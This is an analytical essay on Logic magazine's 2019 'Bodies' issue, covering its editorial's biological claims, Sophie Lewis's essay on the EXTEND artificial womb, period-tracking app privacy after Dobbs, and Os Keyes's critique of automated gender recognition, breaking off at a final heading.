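# Logic Magazine's "Bodies" Issue (2019) on Biometrics, Health Data and Facial Recognition

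## What is the "Bodies" issue, and what does it argue?

"Bodies", published in August 2019, is the eighth issue of *Logic*, a small American print magazine about technology and its politics. It is about how computers track, measure and change human bodies, and how they connect one body to another. The magazine's concerns overlap with those of researchers and campaigners who were then building a case against facial recognition and other software that sorts people by their features.

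### The magazine

*Logic* began publishing in 2017. Jim Fingal, Christa Hartsock, Ben Tarnoff, Xiaowei Wang and Moira Weigel signed its opening editorial, which is preserved in a dataset of the magazine's text on the machine-learning site Hugging Face. They had decided to start a magazine in 2016, before Donald Trump won the presidency, because mainstream writing about technology disappointed them. In the editorial, they bluntly declared their opposition to Trump and predicted that his administration would hunt people it did not want "with databases and drones".

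Logic's editors thought technology journalism dealt in caricature, portraying tech as heroic or heinous and focusing mostly on a handful of founders. They wanted to ask instead how the tools work, who pays for them and builds them, whom they enrich or impoverish, and which futures they make possible or prevent. The magazine's title plays on two senses of the word. Social scientists use "logic" to mean the rules by which groups of people operate, while engineers use it to mean the rules that govern the path to a goal.

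Each print issue has a theme. Logic Magazine's shop lists Sex, Justice, Scale, Failure, Play and China before Bodies, and Nature after it. The magazine later took the name *Logic(s)* and now publishes twice a year. It returned to the body in September 2024 with an issue called "Medicine and the Body", in which Abdurahman, Jones and Falco (2024) emphasize the ties between medical technology and the military.

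Two pieces certainly belong to the 2019 issue, and what follows is based on them. *Logic* released the unsigned editorial, "Meatspace", shortly before the issue itself. Sophie Lewis's *Do Electric Sheep Dream of Water Babies?* (2019) is an essay on artificial wombs, and its web page carries the issue's label and the date 3 August 2019.

### From cyberspace to meatspace

"Meatspace" is old internet slang for the physical world, as opposed to cyberspace. John Perry Barlow, a lyricist for the Grateful Dead and co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, famously contrasted the two in "A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace", published on 8 February 1996. He argued that governments had no authority online, partly because states rule by their power over bodies and cyberspace had no bodies to coerce. The shop page for Logic Magazine's *Issue 8* opens with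 Barlow's line that the online world "is not where bodies live".

This promised equality, because nobody in a 1990s chatroom could see or hear the person typing, so nobody could hold their race or sex against them. But the art historian Kris Paulsen argued in *Flesh in the Machine* (2020) that people who said nothing about themselves were assumed to be white and male, so anonymity left the old hierarchy in place. Paulsen draws on the media theorist Lisa Nakamura, who described users adopting other people's identities as a kind of tourism, with no consequences for them offline. Barlow had mixed feelings too. In 1990, six years before the declaration, he compared being in cyberspace to having had everything amputated.

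The editorial first argues that the separation is over. Computers became cheaper and smaller, and they moved off the desk. Logic's shop page says they moved into pockets, homes, sex toys and medical implants. In the magazine's second issue, *Your Vibrator is a Spy* (Glover, 2017) had already warned that app-controlled sex toys could expose people's intimate lives to surveillance.

The issue then makes a stronger claim, that the internet "is not only tracking our bodies" but changing them. An early *Logic* article in the Hugging Face dataset, from well before "Bodies", shows how tracking can change what someone does, even when the measurement is poor. The writer spent a week meditating in a Muse, a consumer headband that records the brain's electrical activity and plays it back as sound, with crashing waves for a busy mind and birdsong for a calm one. The first five-minute session had not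 felt calm at all, but it earned 602 "calm points", a unit the writer could not interpret. The writer came to suspect that the readings were mostly noise, but still wanted to beat the previous score.

The third step concerns the word "body", which the editors write seems to name the most solid thing there is. But people also speak of a body of land or a body of knowledge, using the word for anything they want to hold together as one thing. Real bodies, the editors argue, were never so self-contained. This leads to their thesis that new technologies "network our bodies in new kinds of relationships", which appears in the extract reprinted in e-flux Conversations' *How Technology Is Reconfiguring our Bodies*. The art journal's forum welcomed this as a change from the cliché that phones and the internet alienate people from their bodies. But the thesis is compatible with a good deal of alienation,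 since it leaves open whether these relationships are good and who controls them.

*Logic* did not reject Barlow entirely. Its description of the issue ends with two questions: which dreams of disembodiment are worth keeping, and when people must insist that bodies matter. Someone whom a camera keeps misreading has good reason to want a place where nobody can see their face. But they may also have to insist that their body matters if the engineers tested the camera on people who look nothing like them.

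### Do the biological examples hold?

To show that no body is an island, the editors offer a run of examples from biology. Several are shaky.

They write that menstrual cycles "sync". The idea goes back to Martha McClintock, who reported in *Nature* in 1971 that the cycles of women living in the same college dormitory drew closer together over the year. Later studies did not support this. Zhengwei Yang and Jeffrey Schank followed 186 women in Chinese dormitories for over a year and concluded in 2006 that their cycles did not synchronise. An Oxford researcher then studied 360 pairs of people with the period-tracking app Clue and found that their cycles were more likely to drift apart than together. Palette Poetry's *Periodic #6* (2019) reported that result about two weeks before the date on the *Logic* issue. It also gave a 1999 figure that 70% of people talk about syncing with those around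 them.

Arithmetic explains much of that belief. Two people with 28-day cycles can never start their periods more than 14 days apart, and by chance they will be 7 days apart on average. If one person has a 28-day cycle and the other a 30-day cycle, the gap changes by two days each cycle. If they start 14 days apart, their periods will coincide about seven cycles later and then separate again. People who notice the overlap and forget the other months will think the cycles have synced.

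The editorial is more accurate about mirror neurons, cells that fire both when an animal does something and when it watches another do it. Researchers in Parma found them in macaque monkeys in the early 1990s, and Roy Mukamel and colleagues recorded such cells in human epilepsy patients in 2010. The editorial describes a stranger waving across a library while the hand area of the watcher's brain "lights up". That is roughly right, since watching a hand move does engage regions that help to move one's own. The editorial's argument does not depend on the much bigger claim that mirror neurons explain empathy or the reading of intentions, which has lost support since the 1990s. Cecilia Heyes and Caroline Catmur reviewed the evidence in 2022 and concluded that the cells probably help with simpler tasks, such as telling one type of grip from another.

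According to the editorial, artificial hormones from plastics and pesticides seep into soil and rivers and make "mutants", so that male lizards start spawning eggs. Some industrial chemicals do imitate or block hormones, and can redirect an animal's sexual development. But the best-known case of males laying eggs involves frogs. Tyrone Hayes and colleagues reported in 2010 that about a tenth of the genetically male African clawed frogs they raised in water containing the weedkiller atrazine became females that produced viable eggs. Research funded by Syngenta, which makes atrazine, had found no such effect on the frogs' development, and the dispute has been long and bitter. Some genetically male lizards also lay eggs, but the cause is heat. Clare Holleley and colleagues found them among wild Australian bearded dragons in 2015. "Mutants" is the wrong word for both the frogs and the lizards,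 because neither process requires any change to the animal's DNA.

The editors call hiccups contagious, apparently confusing them with yawns. Their only example that needs no correction is pregnancy, which they describe as a monster with two hearts.

The examples support the premise that bodies were already entangled before computers arrived, and pregnancy and infectious disease are enough to establish it. They don't support the thesis, which is about new relationships and so needs examples from technology. The Clue study is a good one, because an app gathered the menstrual cycles of hundreds of people and a researcher could then compare them in a way that was hardly practical before. The headband article has another, which would have served the editorial better than the lizards. Its author visited a psychologist who had helped to build a database of thousands of "normal" brains, against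 which a clinic could measure a paying client's. The author objected that data from many people supported care that few of them could afford. This relationship between bodies is new, and it is unequal in a way that someone could try to fix.

### Bodies as data

The largest network of this kind relies on biometrics, the measurement of bodily features to identify or sort people. Faces, fingerprints and irises are the familiar features. GCDI's *Body Language*, a post from a digital research group at the City University of New York, cites the writer Sanjana Varghese's warning about others, including gait, voice and ear shape.

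Facial recognition is software that compares an image of a face with stored images to confirm or find out who someone is. It typically converts each face into a list of numbers and calculates how similar two lists are. If the score passes a threshold, the system reports a match. Unlocking a phone takes one comparison, between the face in front of the camera and the owner's. A police search for an unknown suspect may take millions, so even a small error rate can produce many false matches. If the software wrongly matches two strangers once in every 100,000 comparisons, searching a million photographs would turn up about ten innocent people. Raising the threshold would reduce that number, but the software would then miss more true matches.

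The editors' thesis is close to literally true of police facial recognition. By 2016, at least 26 American states let police run or request facial recognition searches of driver's licence and ID photos, and about half of American adults were in a collection that police searched this way. Each search compares a suspect's face with those of people who have nothing to do with the case and who gave the state their picture so that they could drive.

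Algorithmic bias occurs when software that makes or guides decisions produces systematically worse errors or outcomes for some groups than for others. If the false match rate in the example above were one in 100,000 for one group and one in 10,000 for another at the same threshold, a million photographs of each group would yield ten wrong names for the first and a hundred for the second. A single overall accuracy figure would not show this difference.

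Some of *Logic*'s writers saw a more basic problem than error rates. One passage in the Hugging Face dataset, which does not record the issue it came from, argues that machine learning makes inequality look natural. According to the passage, ranking some people below others used to take constant work by priests, scientists and statesmen, and software now does part of that work, disguised by the computer's reputation for neutrality. If that is right, a system with equal error rates could still do harm because its categories are at fault. Os Keyes made a similar argument in *Logic* about software that assigns people a gender from their faces.

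### Is "bodies" the right word?

Marina Vishmidt, a theorist of art and labour, objected to this way of talking in "Bodies in Space", a 2020 essay in *Radical Philosophy*. She was criticising political vocabulary in general, not *Logic*. By then activists and academics often spoke of "bodies" where they might once have said people, workers or citizens. Vishmidt argues that the word sounds concrete but can be falsely so, because a body with no job, legal status or history is a very abstract idea of a person. Everyone has a body that can be hurt, so the word tends to blur the differences that a political argument has to address.

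The editorial can be partly defended against the charge that it treats the body as something fundamental, because it states outright that "body" is a metaphor and that people project wholeness onto it. The technology offers a better defence. A face-matching system leaves out a person's job, history and reasons for being in the street, and keeps a list of numbers derived from their face. "Bodies" is an accurate word for what biometric systems work with, and critics need a name for the abstraction these systems create.

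That reply does not justify the "our" in "our bodies". The editors use one pronoun for both the person who searches a face database and the person whose licence photograph comes up as a false match, though the two are in the network on very different terms. Asking *Logic*'s own launch questions, about who builds a tool and whom it impoverishes, would distinguish the two. Lewis does ask them about artificial wombs, wanting to know who would gain if a machine took over pregnancy.

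## What does the issue say about pregnancy, health data and disability?

The issue's one confirmed article on reproduction is by Lewis, who also wrote *Full Surrogacy Now: Feminism Against Family*. It is about a device for very premature babies that surgeons at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia were testing on lambs. The device is officially called EXTEND (Extrauterine Environment for Neonatal Development), but most people know it as the biobag or the artificial womb.

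Lewis exchanged emails with Emily Partridge, one of the inventors, and waited in the hospital's reception areas hoping to see a lamb. The hospital declined to take part after she told the press officer that she was interested in the history of ectogenesis, or gestation outside a human body. The scientist she interviewed, Thomas Shaffer, had no role in the lamb experiments. Her account of the device therefore needs checking against the team's papers.

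### How the device works

The lungs of a baby delivered at 23 weeks are not ready for air. A ventilator can keep the baby alive, but breathing gas so early interrupts the lungs' growth and often leaves chronic lung disease. In the womb, a fetus breathes fluid in and out and gets its oxygen from the placenta through the umbilical cord. EXTEND is meant to maintain these conditions for a few more weeks.

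In *An extra-uterine system to physiologically support the extreme premature lamb* (2017), Partridge, Davey and colleagues describe how surgeons anaesthetise the ewe, open her uterus and put short tubes into the lamb's umbilical arteries and vein. The tubes lead to an oxygenator, which adds oxygen to the blood and removes carbon dioxide. Once blood is flowing through it, the surgeons close off the cord's connection to the ewe. They then seal the lamb in a clear plastic bag of warm salt solution, which they replace continuously to carry away waste and germs. Sugar, amino acids and iron go straight into the lamb's bloodstream. The circuit has no pump because the lamb's heart drives the blood, as it would through a placenta.

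The team tested the final design on eight lambs. Five began at 105 to 108 days of a 145-day pregnancy and stayed in the bag for 25 to 28 days. The other three began at 115 to 120 days and stayed for 20 to 28 days. The longest runs ended only because the rules for the animal experiments limited them to 28 days. The lambs grew about as fast as lambs of the same breed in the womb, opened their eyes and grew wool, and their lungs matured on schedule.

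Lewis gets most of this right, but she wrongly gives the previous record as four hours, set in Philadelphia in 1998. Partridge and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that kept goat fetuses alive for up to 543 hours, or more than 22 days. Those goats needed dialysis and constant paralysing drugs, and they died when their lungs failed. EXTEND improved the animals' health much more than their survival time. Lewis also describes the procedure as ending with the lamb's death and dissection, but one lamb from an earlier version of the system spent 12 days on the circuit, learned to breathe air and was still alive at six months, when a brain scan found no damage.

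The results say less about the brain than about the lungs. Very premature babies are prone to bleeding in the germinal matrix, a fragile region deep in the brain. In lambs this region matures by about day 70, so the experiments could not show whether EXTEND makes such bleeding more likely. This is a serious gap, because the circuit requires heparin, a drug that stops blood from clotting. (The team points out that ventilators may themselves contribute to bleeding, so avoiding them could help.)

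Size was another problem, because the lambs weighed at least a kilogram at the start, about twice as much as many babies at 23 weeks. When the team tried lambs of 480 to 750 grams, too much blood flowed through the circuit, the animals swelled with fluid, and the runs lasted only five to eight days.

The team has since worked on those younger animals. Peers de Nieuwburgh, Dave and colleagues explain in *Assessment of extremely premature lambs* (2024) that a lamb's brain matures faster than a human's, so lambs must be at 90 to 105 days for a fair comparison with a baby at 23 to 25 weeks. In *Fetal heart and surroundings*, published in November 2025, three lambs delivered at 91 to 93 days spent 16 to 24 days on the system, a large improvement on the earlier five to eight days.

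### Lewis's argument

Lewis begins by calling fetuses a separate, aquatic species, which goes further than Shaffer's remark to her that "fetuses are not little adults". The issue's editorial also describes the fetus as an aquatic creature. Lewis is answering anti-abortion campaigners who see a small person in an ultrasound image. Her claim is a biological metaphor, and it makes a weak argument because the same creature may be breathing air in an incubator a day later. Needing different medical care also doesn't settle anyone's moral status. Lewis half concedes that the bag helps her opponents, because anyone could tickle the fetus through the plastic and watch it react.

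Lewis mainly accuses the scientists of contradicting themselves. They present EXTEND as a bridge for premature babies from about 23 weeks to 28, when the chance of survival can exceed 90%, and deny wanting to replace pregnancy. Yet they told television audiences that "the lamb is getting everything it would be getting inside Mom". Lewis calls this doublespeak, though not conscious. She thinks the ambiguity suited a poorly funded project that needed the goodwill of an anti-abortion government.

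She then describes two opposite uses for a more complete artificial womb. Pregnancy kills about 300,000 people a year and injures millions, so a machine that let people stop gestating could do great good. But opponents of abortion could argue that nobody needs to end a fetus's life if a machine can gestate it, and so deny the pregnant person any say in whether it lives. People were already divided over artificial wombs a century ago, when communists, pacifists and near-fascists all expected them fairly soon. Some feared them as a feminist plot against men, others as a plot to make women redundant.

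Lewis also denies that the bag gestates anything. Following the theorist Irina Aristarkhova, she describes pregnancy as a kind of nursing, in which two bodies touch and alter each other. She says that a plastic sheath, salt water and an oxygenator leave this out. She ultimately wants a "queer gestational commune" in which people could pause, share, transfer or walk away from pregnancies. She writes that this would require the public to take reproductive technology from the elites who monopolise it.

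### Does the argument hold?

Lewis overstates the contradiction. Researchers can try to copy the womb from week 23 to week 28 without trying to copy it from week 15. Partridge and colleagues state that they do not aim to extend the limits of viability, the point at which a fetus can survive outside the womb, and they expect physical obstacles before 22 to 23 weeks. Their later work on younger lambs does not show bad faith, because those lambs are a better match for the same human babies.

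Lewis has better reason to doubt that the device is only for babies who would be in intensive care anyway. The 2017 paper lists other possible uses, including support for fetuses whose placentas are failing, early delivery to repair malformed hearts and lungs, and gene therapy given directly to the fetus. Some of these would mean removing a fetus that could have stayed in the womb. Lewis seems to have lost her interview over the word "ectogenesis", which is now an ordinary medical term. *Artificial Placenta and Partial Ectogenesis for Extremely Preterm Infants*, a review from March 2026, uses "partial ectogenesis" for this kind of temporary support.

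Whatever the researchers intended, the device could have narrowed abortion rights without any legislature voting on it. In 2019 American states could not ban abortion before viability, which the Supreme Court had defined to include survival with artificial aid, so a better device could have made viability earlier. *Ectogestation ethics*, published the same year, argues that longer gestation outside the body should not necessarily change abortion policy.

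The Supreme Court ended the federal right to abortion in June 2022, in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, so states no longer need an artificial womb to justify an early ban. The technology could still lead to earlier bans in states that draw the line at viability, depending on how they define it. Michigan's constitution defines a fetus as viable if it could survive without "extraordinary medical measures", so survival in an artificial womb probably wouldn't count. Ohio's refers to "reasonable measures", which might include an artificial womb if the device became routine.

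Surgery is an obstacle to both futures Lewis describes. Moving a human fetus into EXTEND would require a specialised caesarean, and Partridge and colleagues acknowledge that the cut in the uterus could cause the mother lasting harm. A state that used the device in place of abortion would have to force people to have major surgery. A commune that used it to share out pregnancies would need the same operation for each handover, and nobody can yet put a fetus back into a womb, so a pregnancy cannot yet be "paused" or "transferred" in the way this future requires.

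EXTEND also could do little about the 300,000 deaths. It takes over after more than half of a pregnancy, while laboratories have grown human embryos for only about two weeks, and no technology covers the months between. About nine in ten maternal deaths happen in poorer countries, often from bleeding or high blood pressure that much cheaper care could treat. Lewis says that today's work on premature babies has nothing to do with reproductive justice, and she presents the commune as a hope. But she says very little about how it would work, and doesn't explain who would look after a pregnancy that everyone had abandoned.

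The evidence from the lambs is mixed on whether the bag gestates. Lewis's formula leaves out the feeding, the hormone that boosts red blood cells and the constant medical adjustment, all of which replace work the ewe's body would have done. With that help, the lambs' lungs and bodies developed normally for four weeks without the touch that Lewis considers essential. However, the researchers admit that real amniotic fluid contains growth factors missing from theirs, and that their conclusions about the brain "must be qualified". If the missing relationship matters to a fetus, the effects would most likely appear in the brain, and lambs are poorly suited to testing for them.

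Of her questions, the one about ownership is now the most relevant. In 2019 she described a team with patents, a trademark and a basement laboratory. Peers de Nieuwburgh and colleagues' 2024 paper listed Vitara Biomedical among its affiliations. The company was set up to bring the device to market and had reportedly raised about $100 million. Private investors will strongly influence who gets an artificial womb and what it costs.

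The essay doesn't discuss disability, although it is central to the medicine. According to Partridge and colleagues, prematurity accounts for half of all cerebral palsy in the United States, and saving ever younger babies has increased the total number who live with severe complications. The surgeons treat disability only as damage to prevent. In an issue about bodies, the magazine could have asked disabled people who were born prematurely what they thought of that view.

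### What happened to the human trials?

Lewis wrote that the team hoped to begin trials with human babies in 2020 or 2021, and that it already had an investigational device exemption from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which lets researchers test an unapproved device on people. The trials did not begin then. It also seems doubtful that the team had an exemption for such a trial, because in September 2023 the FDA asked its outside advisers on children's medicine to spend two days discussing what evidence a first human trial would need and how to run one ethically.

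The January 2024 article *Exogestation for treating premature births and congenital diseases* described the field as slowly approaching a first trial. In December 2025, *Artificial Womb Technology for Extremely Premature Neonates* was still reviewing results from before any human testing. The Philadelphia team does not appear to have started a human trial since.

Ordinary care has made such a trial harder to justify. Edward Bell and colleagues reported in 2022 that, in a network of American research hospitals, 30% of actively treated babies born at 22 weeks survived to go home, as did 56% of those born at 23 weeks. Parents would have to give up those odds, and the mother would have to accept riskier surgery, for a device no baby had ever used. The youngest babies have the least to lose, so a first trial would be easiest to justify at the edge of viability, which the team has promised not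 to move.

### Period-tracking data

No article on health data, fertility data or disability can be confirmed as part of the "Bodies" issue. Period-tracking apps are still useful context because Lewis's question about control over pregnancy also applies to them, and they already affect millions of people.

These apps collect much more than dates. Usher Institute's *Period Tracking Apps* mentions entries for sex, vaginal discharge, caffeine and brittle hair. Such a log can reveal a pregnancy or wrongly suggest one. If someone with a 28-day cycle records a period on 3 April and the next on 20 June, she may have been pregnant in between, or she may have forgotten to open the app in May. Novotny and Hutchinson (2019), in *Data Our Bodies Tell*, studied the fertility app Glow three months before "Bodies" appeared. They found it promised users power over their reproductive health but often reduced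 their control, and they proposed redesigning how such apps ask for consent.

The company that runs an app can usually read a user's log, and so can any business it shares the data with. Police can demand the log with a warrant or subpoena. HIPAA, the main American law on medical privacy, applies to doctors and insurers but generally not to apps.

Flo, one of the most popular of these apps, included free software from Facebook and Google that measures how people use an app and helps to target advertising. When a user entered certain information, the software sent the tech company a labelled signal, such as "R_PREGNANCY_WEEK_CHOSEN", along with an identifier for the phone. The *Wall Street Journal* exposed the practice in February 2019, six months before the *Logic* issue. In 2021 Flo settled a Federal Trade Commission complaint that it had misled its users.

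Period-tracking records became more dangerous after the *Dobbs* decision, when many states banned most abortions. Flo added an anonymous mode within months, and Washington State passed a law in 2023 that protects health data held by apps. The federal government added HIPAA protections for reproductive health records in 2024, but a judge in Texas struck most of them down a year later. The best-known prosecution so far, however, relied on Facebook messages about abortion pills, which Nebraska police obtained, between a mother and her teenage daughter. Both went to jail. People worried about prosecution probably have more to fear from their messages and search history than from a period log.

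Flo's users also sued. In August 2025 a federal jury in San Francisco found that Meta, which owns Facebook, had violated California's privacy law by recording their confidential communications without consent. Meta denied wrongdoing and said it forbids developers to send it health information. The law allows damages of $5,000 per violation, which could in theory total billions of dollars across millions of users.

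The other defendants settled. Google agreed to pay $48 million, Flo $8 million and the analytics company Flurry $3.5 million. Law360's *Judge 'Put Off' By Atty Fee Bid In $59.5M Menstrual App Deal* reported that by late October 2026 the judge had said he would approve the combined $59.5 million. He cut the lawyers' request for $19 million by 5%, complaining that they were taking money from consumers. The case punished companies for sharing data without permission, but an app can still collect the same data with permission, and a court can still order the app's owner to hand it over.

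### Medicine and war

The 2024 issue of *Logic(s)* on medicine, number 21, addresses a different danger. In their opening statement, Abdurahman and colleagues ask how to give a platform to survivors of attempts to annihilate their way of life, attempts that American weapons development and foreign policy funded or enabled. They also ask how computing relates to premature death across borders. The statement concerns the state's role in arming people who kill, whereas Lewis's essay discusses its role in regulating abortion and paying for research.

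The editors are also blunter about responsibility. They object to language that describes weapons and automated decision systems as sentient or autonomous, because such systems follow from "human intention and political insistence". The 2019 editorial made new technologies the subject of its central sentence, as though they connected people's bodies by themselves. The later wording is better because it draws attention to whoever ordered, paid for and used the system.

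DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has spent heavily on prosthetic arms that respond to signals from the wearer's nerves or brain, partly because so many soldiers lost limbs in Iraq and Afghanistan. But military money does not make the arm a weapon, and a civilian who lost an arm in a factory can use one too. The editors' case about military ties is much stronger where an army uses the technology to decide whom to kill.

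## What did Logic's writers say about machines that classify faces and bodies?

*Logic* published its main argument about software that classifies faces in "Nature", the issue after "Bodies". In *The Body Instrumental*, dated 7 December 2019, Os Keyes (2019) attacked automated gender recognition (AGR), software that assigns a gender label to a person from an image. None of the pieces confirmed as part of "Bodies" is about facial recognition, biometric surveillance or machine classification. Logic Magazine's description of the issue doesn't list its contents, so "Bodies" may have included a piece on one of these subjects.

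The "Bodies" editorial said little about how the internet changes bodies, and Keyes offers a mechanism.

### How AGR works

Automatic gender recognition (AGR) sorts people by gender without identifying them. Unlike facial recognition, it needs no collection of known faces and can classify strangers, who may not notice the camera.

The software first finds a face in the picture, crops it and turns it into numbers. Keyes describes systems that examine the cheekbones, jawline and eyebrows and compare them with a template. Most newer systems use a neural network that learns which patterns in the image are useful. Its developers train it on thousands of photographs labelled male or female, adjusting it until its answers mostly match the labels. Given a new face, it might produce a score of 0.83 for "female", and it reports "female" because the score is above 0.5. A face that scores 0.51 gets the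 same label, and no score produces the label "neither".

A gender classifier can rely on customs, such as wearing makeup, as well as bone structure. When Vidya Muthukumar and colleagues at IBM examined one in 2018, they found that lip and eye makeup strongly pushed it towards "female".

Another system then uses the label. Keyes mentions billboards that choose advertisements by gender, including a research proposal to show men cars and women dresses, and doors that control entry to bathrooms and changing rooms. In the essay's gentler opening example, Berlin's transport company cut 21% off women's tickets for Equal Pay Day in March 2019, to match the German gender pay gap. Keyes says machines gave the discount by analysing buyers' faces. The essay's picture of such a machine comes from an advertising agency's promotional video, so the example is better evidence of a publicity campaign than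 of everyday use.

If the machine mistook a woman for a man, she would have paid about €1.50 more for a day ticket. The same mistake at a changing-room door could keep her out. Keyes calls this an "algorithmic bathroom bill", after the American laws that restrict which bathrooms transgender people may use.

### Can software read gender from a face?

Keyes's first claim is that nobody can tell a person's gender from their appearance, so software can't either. This is too strong as a claim about prediction, because most people's gender is the one others would guess, and software guesses it well. But a face is only evidence of gender, and it is most likely to mislead when the person is trans or doesn't dress and look as others expect. Keyes's objection to putting automatic gender recognition on doors depends only on this weaker claim.

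Keyes had already reviewed 58 research papers on automatic gender recognition (AGR) in "The Misgendering Machines" (2018). They found that 55 treated gender as having only two values, 42 treated it as fixed for life, and 35 treated it as a matter of physiology. These figures describe researchers' assumptions and don't measure how often a product makes mistakes.

For another 2018 study, Foad Hamidi, Morgan Klaus Scheuerman and Stacy Branham interviewed 13 transgender people about AGR, three of whom designed technology themselves. The participants' attitudes were overwhelmingly negative. They doubted that software could recognise something as subjective and social as gender, and they worried about privacy and the harm of being misgendered by a machine. Thirteen interviews can't show how common these views are, but they show that the objection goes beyond accuracy. Someone who doesn't want strangers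 to know that they are trans might find a correct guess as threatening as a wrong one.

Scheuerman, Jacob Paul and Jed Brubaker measured the errors in 2019. They collected 2,450 photographs from Instagram, 350 for each of seven hashtags that people had used to describe their own gender. They ran the photographs through services sold by Amazon, Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft. The table gives the average error across the four services.

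| Group, by hashtag | Wrong label | Photographs out of 350 |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 1.7% | 6 |
| Men | 2.4% | 8 |
| Trans women | 12.7% | 44 |
| Trans men | 29.5% | 103 |
| Agender, genderqueer and nonbinary people | 100% | 350 in each of three groups |

At worst, a service mislabelled 38% of the trans men. The result in the last row was certain in advance because the services offered only "male" and "female". Scheuerman, a man with long hair, also tried his own photograph, and half of the services labelled him female.

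People who post under a hashtag such as #transman may not look like trans men in general. Some may be early in their transition, and trans men may never use the hashtag if strangers already see them as men. The true error rate for trans men could therefore be lower. Still, a gap of 27 percentage points between the error rates for trans men and other men is too large to dismiss.

### What does a high score measure?

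A company selling AGR could reply that its product is right about nearly everyone, even if it often mislabels trans and nonbinary people. Suppose 1% of the people who pass a camera are trans or nonbinary. If the software mislabels 40% of them and 2% of everyone else, its overall accuracy is 97.6%, only slightly below the 98% it would have scored if no trans or nonbinary people had passed.

Most of the people mislabeled in the same example are neither trans nor nonbinary, a consequence Keyes doesn't discuss. The software makes 19,800 mistakes about people in the majority and 4,000 about people in the minority, even though a trans or nonbinary person is 20 times as likely to get the wrong label. The mislabeled majority includes women with short hair or strong jaws and men with soft features. A door controlled by AGR would turn away many people whom its supporters never meant to exclude.

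The score also depends on where the "right" answers came from. Developers often have people label the photographs. If these annotators take a trans man for a woman and the software does the same, the test counts the answer as correct. When the only labels are male and female, developers must either leave nonbinary people out or label them falsely. Scheuerman and colleagues avoided both problems by using people's own descriptions of themselves. Even the 2018 Gender Shades audit, which found much higher error rates for darker-skinned women, sorted everyone into two genders.

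People are less reliable at judging sex from a face than they think. Researchers who built a neural network called SexNet in 1990 used photographs of 90 young adults without makeup, jewellery or facial hair. People got 11.6% of the faces wrong, while the network got 8.1% wrong. Without those cues, both did noticeably worse than modern software does on ordinary pictures.

A score of 98% on hand-labelled photographs therefore means the software usually agrees with the annotators' guesses. That may be good enough to estimate how many women walked past a shop, but it is a poor reason to override what a particular woman says about her own gender.

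### Does measuring gender change it?

Keyes's second claim is that AGR will reshape gender. This doesn't depend on the first claim, because even an accurate system can change people's behaviour if its classifications affect how they are treated.

The main example comes from medicine. The endocrinologist Harry Benjamin began treating trans people when most doctors wanted to psychoanalyse them until they stopped being trans. In *The Transsexual Phenomenon* (1966), the first medical textbook on the subject, he argued that some of them should have hormones and surgery. To decide which patients qualified, a doctor would study each one's life and state of mind and assign them to one of six types. Types V and VI, the "true transsexuals", could have the full treatment.

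Keyes shows that Benjamin's scale assumed an idea of a normal life. Benjamin expected a woman to be attracted to men and to look feminine, so he thought trans women with a "manly" build should be turned away. He recommended observing patients for up to a year, and wrote that "the psychiatrist must have the last word". His ideas shaped the American manual of mental disorders and the rules of what is now the World Professional Association for Transgender Health (WPATH). According to Keyes, doctors refused care to people who didn't fit his expectations, other trans people doubted them, and some of those refused concluded that they weren't really trans and lived accordingly for decades.

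The theorist Sandy Stone described an even better example in a 1991 essay. Researchers at gender clinics were impressed by how closely their patients matched Benjamin's description. It took them years to realise that the patients had read his book and were passing it around. The patients knew which story would get them treatment, and they told it. Benjamin's scale looked accurate because it had influenced what patients told the researchers.

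Stone's patients may have lied to their doctors without changing how they saw themselves, whereas the people Keyes describes came to see themselves as the category described them. Both happened because patients knew roughly what the doctors wanted and the decision mattered a great deal to them.

AGR often lacks these conditions. Someone who doesn't know that a billboard has classified them can't adjust to it, and has little reason to care which advertisement it shows. Keyes admits that each encounter may matter less than a psychiatrist's verdict, but expects the effects of thousands to add up. In their example, people first call it a bug when software assumes that men have short hair, and later see the long-haired men as the bug. This is plausible for a door or an identity check, where people would quickly learn what gets them through. For advertising it remains a prediction, and Keyes cites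 no study of anyone who changed their appearance or their idea of themselves because of AGR.

Keyes also writes that all technology alters whatever it measures, which is too broad, since a thermometer doesn't noticeably change the weather. They later limit the claim to measuring systems built into "infrastructures of power, gatekeeping, and control", and Benjamin's scale supports this narrower claim well.

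### Why refuse AGR instead of improving it?

Keyes wants legislators to ban AGR, organisations to stop funding it and researchers to stop designing it. They reject new categories, warnings and consent forms, because offering any of these means accepting that someone will use the technology. Trans people resisted Benjamin's scale only after it had become standard, and Keyes thinks it's far better to stop a bad instrument before that happens. Change was slow, and when the essay came out, WPATH's rules still required a year of living in the desired gender before genital surgery. WPATH dropped the requirement only in 2022.

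Adding a nonbinary category shows why gender classifiers are difficult to improve. Nonbinary people have no common look for a classifier to learn, so it would probably apply the label to androgynous faces. It would then mislabel many nonbinary people and many androgynous men and women.

Developers could reduce errors for trans men and women by training on more of their faces, but collecting the images would put the same people under more surveillance. Researchers at the University of North Carolina Wilmington had built a dataset of more than a million images of 38 people from videos that trans people had posted on YouTube about their transitions. They wanted facial recognition to work despite the effects of hormones. *The Verge* reported in 2017 that some of the people in the dataset had never been asked for permission.

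Refusal is harder to defend at American airports. For years, an officer of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) looked at each passenger and pressed a pink or blue button on the body scanner. The machine compared the passenger's body with the norm for that gender and marked any difference for a search. A trans woman could set off the alarm whichever button the officer chose. In 2023 the TSA began installing software that doesn't need the buttons. Berkman Klein Center's *Bomb Body Politics* (2022) treats the agency's record as a "cautionary tale for surveillance reformers", who may protect the "right" bodies while entrenching violence against the "wrong" ones. The new software fits that warning in one respect, since prostheses and ostomy bags can still lead to a search. But sparing trans passengers some unnecessary searches is a real gain, and airports were not going to stop scanning.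 The TSA also did this by removing the gender label, as Keyes would have wanted.

Some uses of AGR are harder to condemn. The Geena Davis Institute, which studies women in film and television, used software to measure screen time in the most popular films of 2015 and found that men got nearly twice as much as women. An error there slightly distorts a total but doesn't deny anyone anything. Keyes could answer that researchers can look up how actors describe themselves, though this works less well for crowds of extras than for stars. Blind people could also reasonably use an app that describes the people in a room, since it gives them information that sighted people get at a glance. These examples support strict limits on how people may use gender labels more than they support a ban on all research.

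### Who stopped labelling gender?

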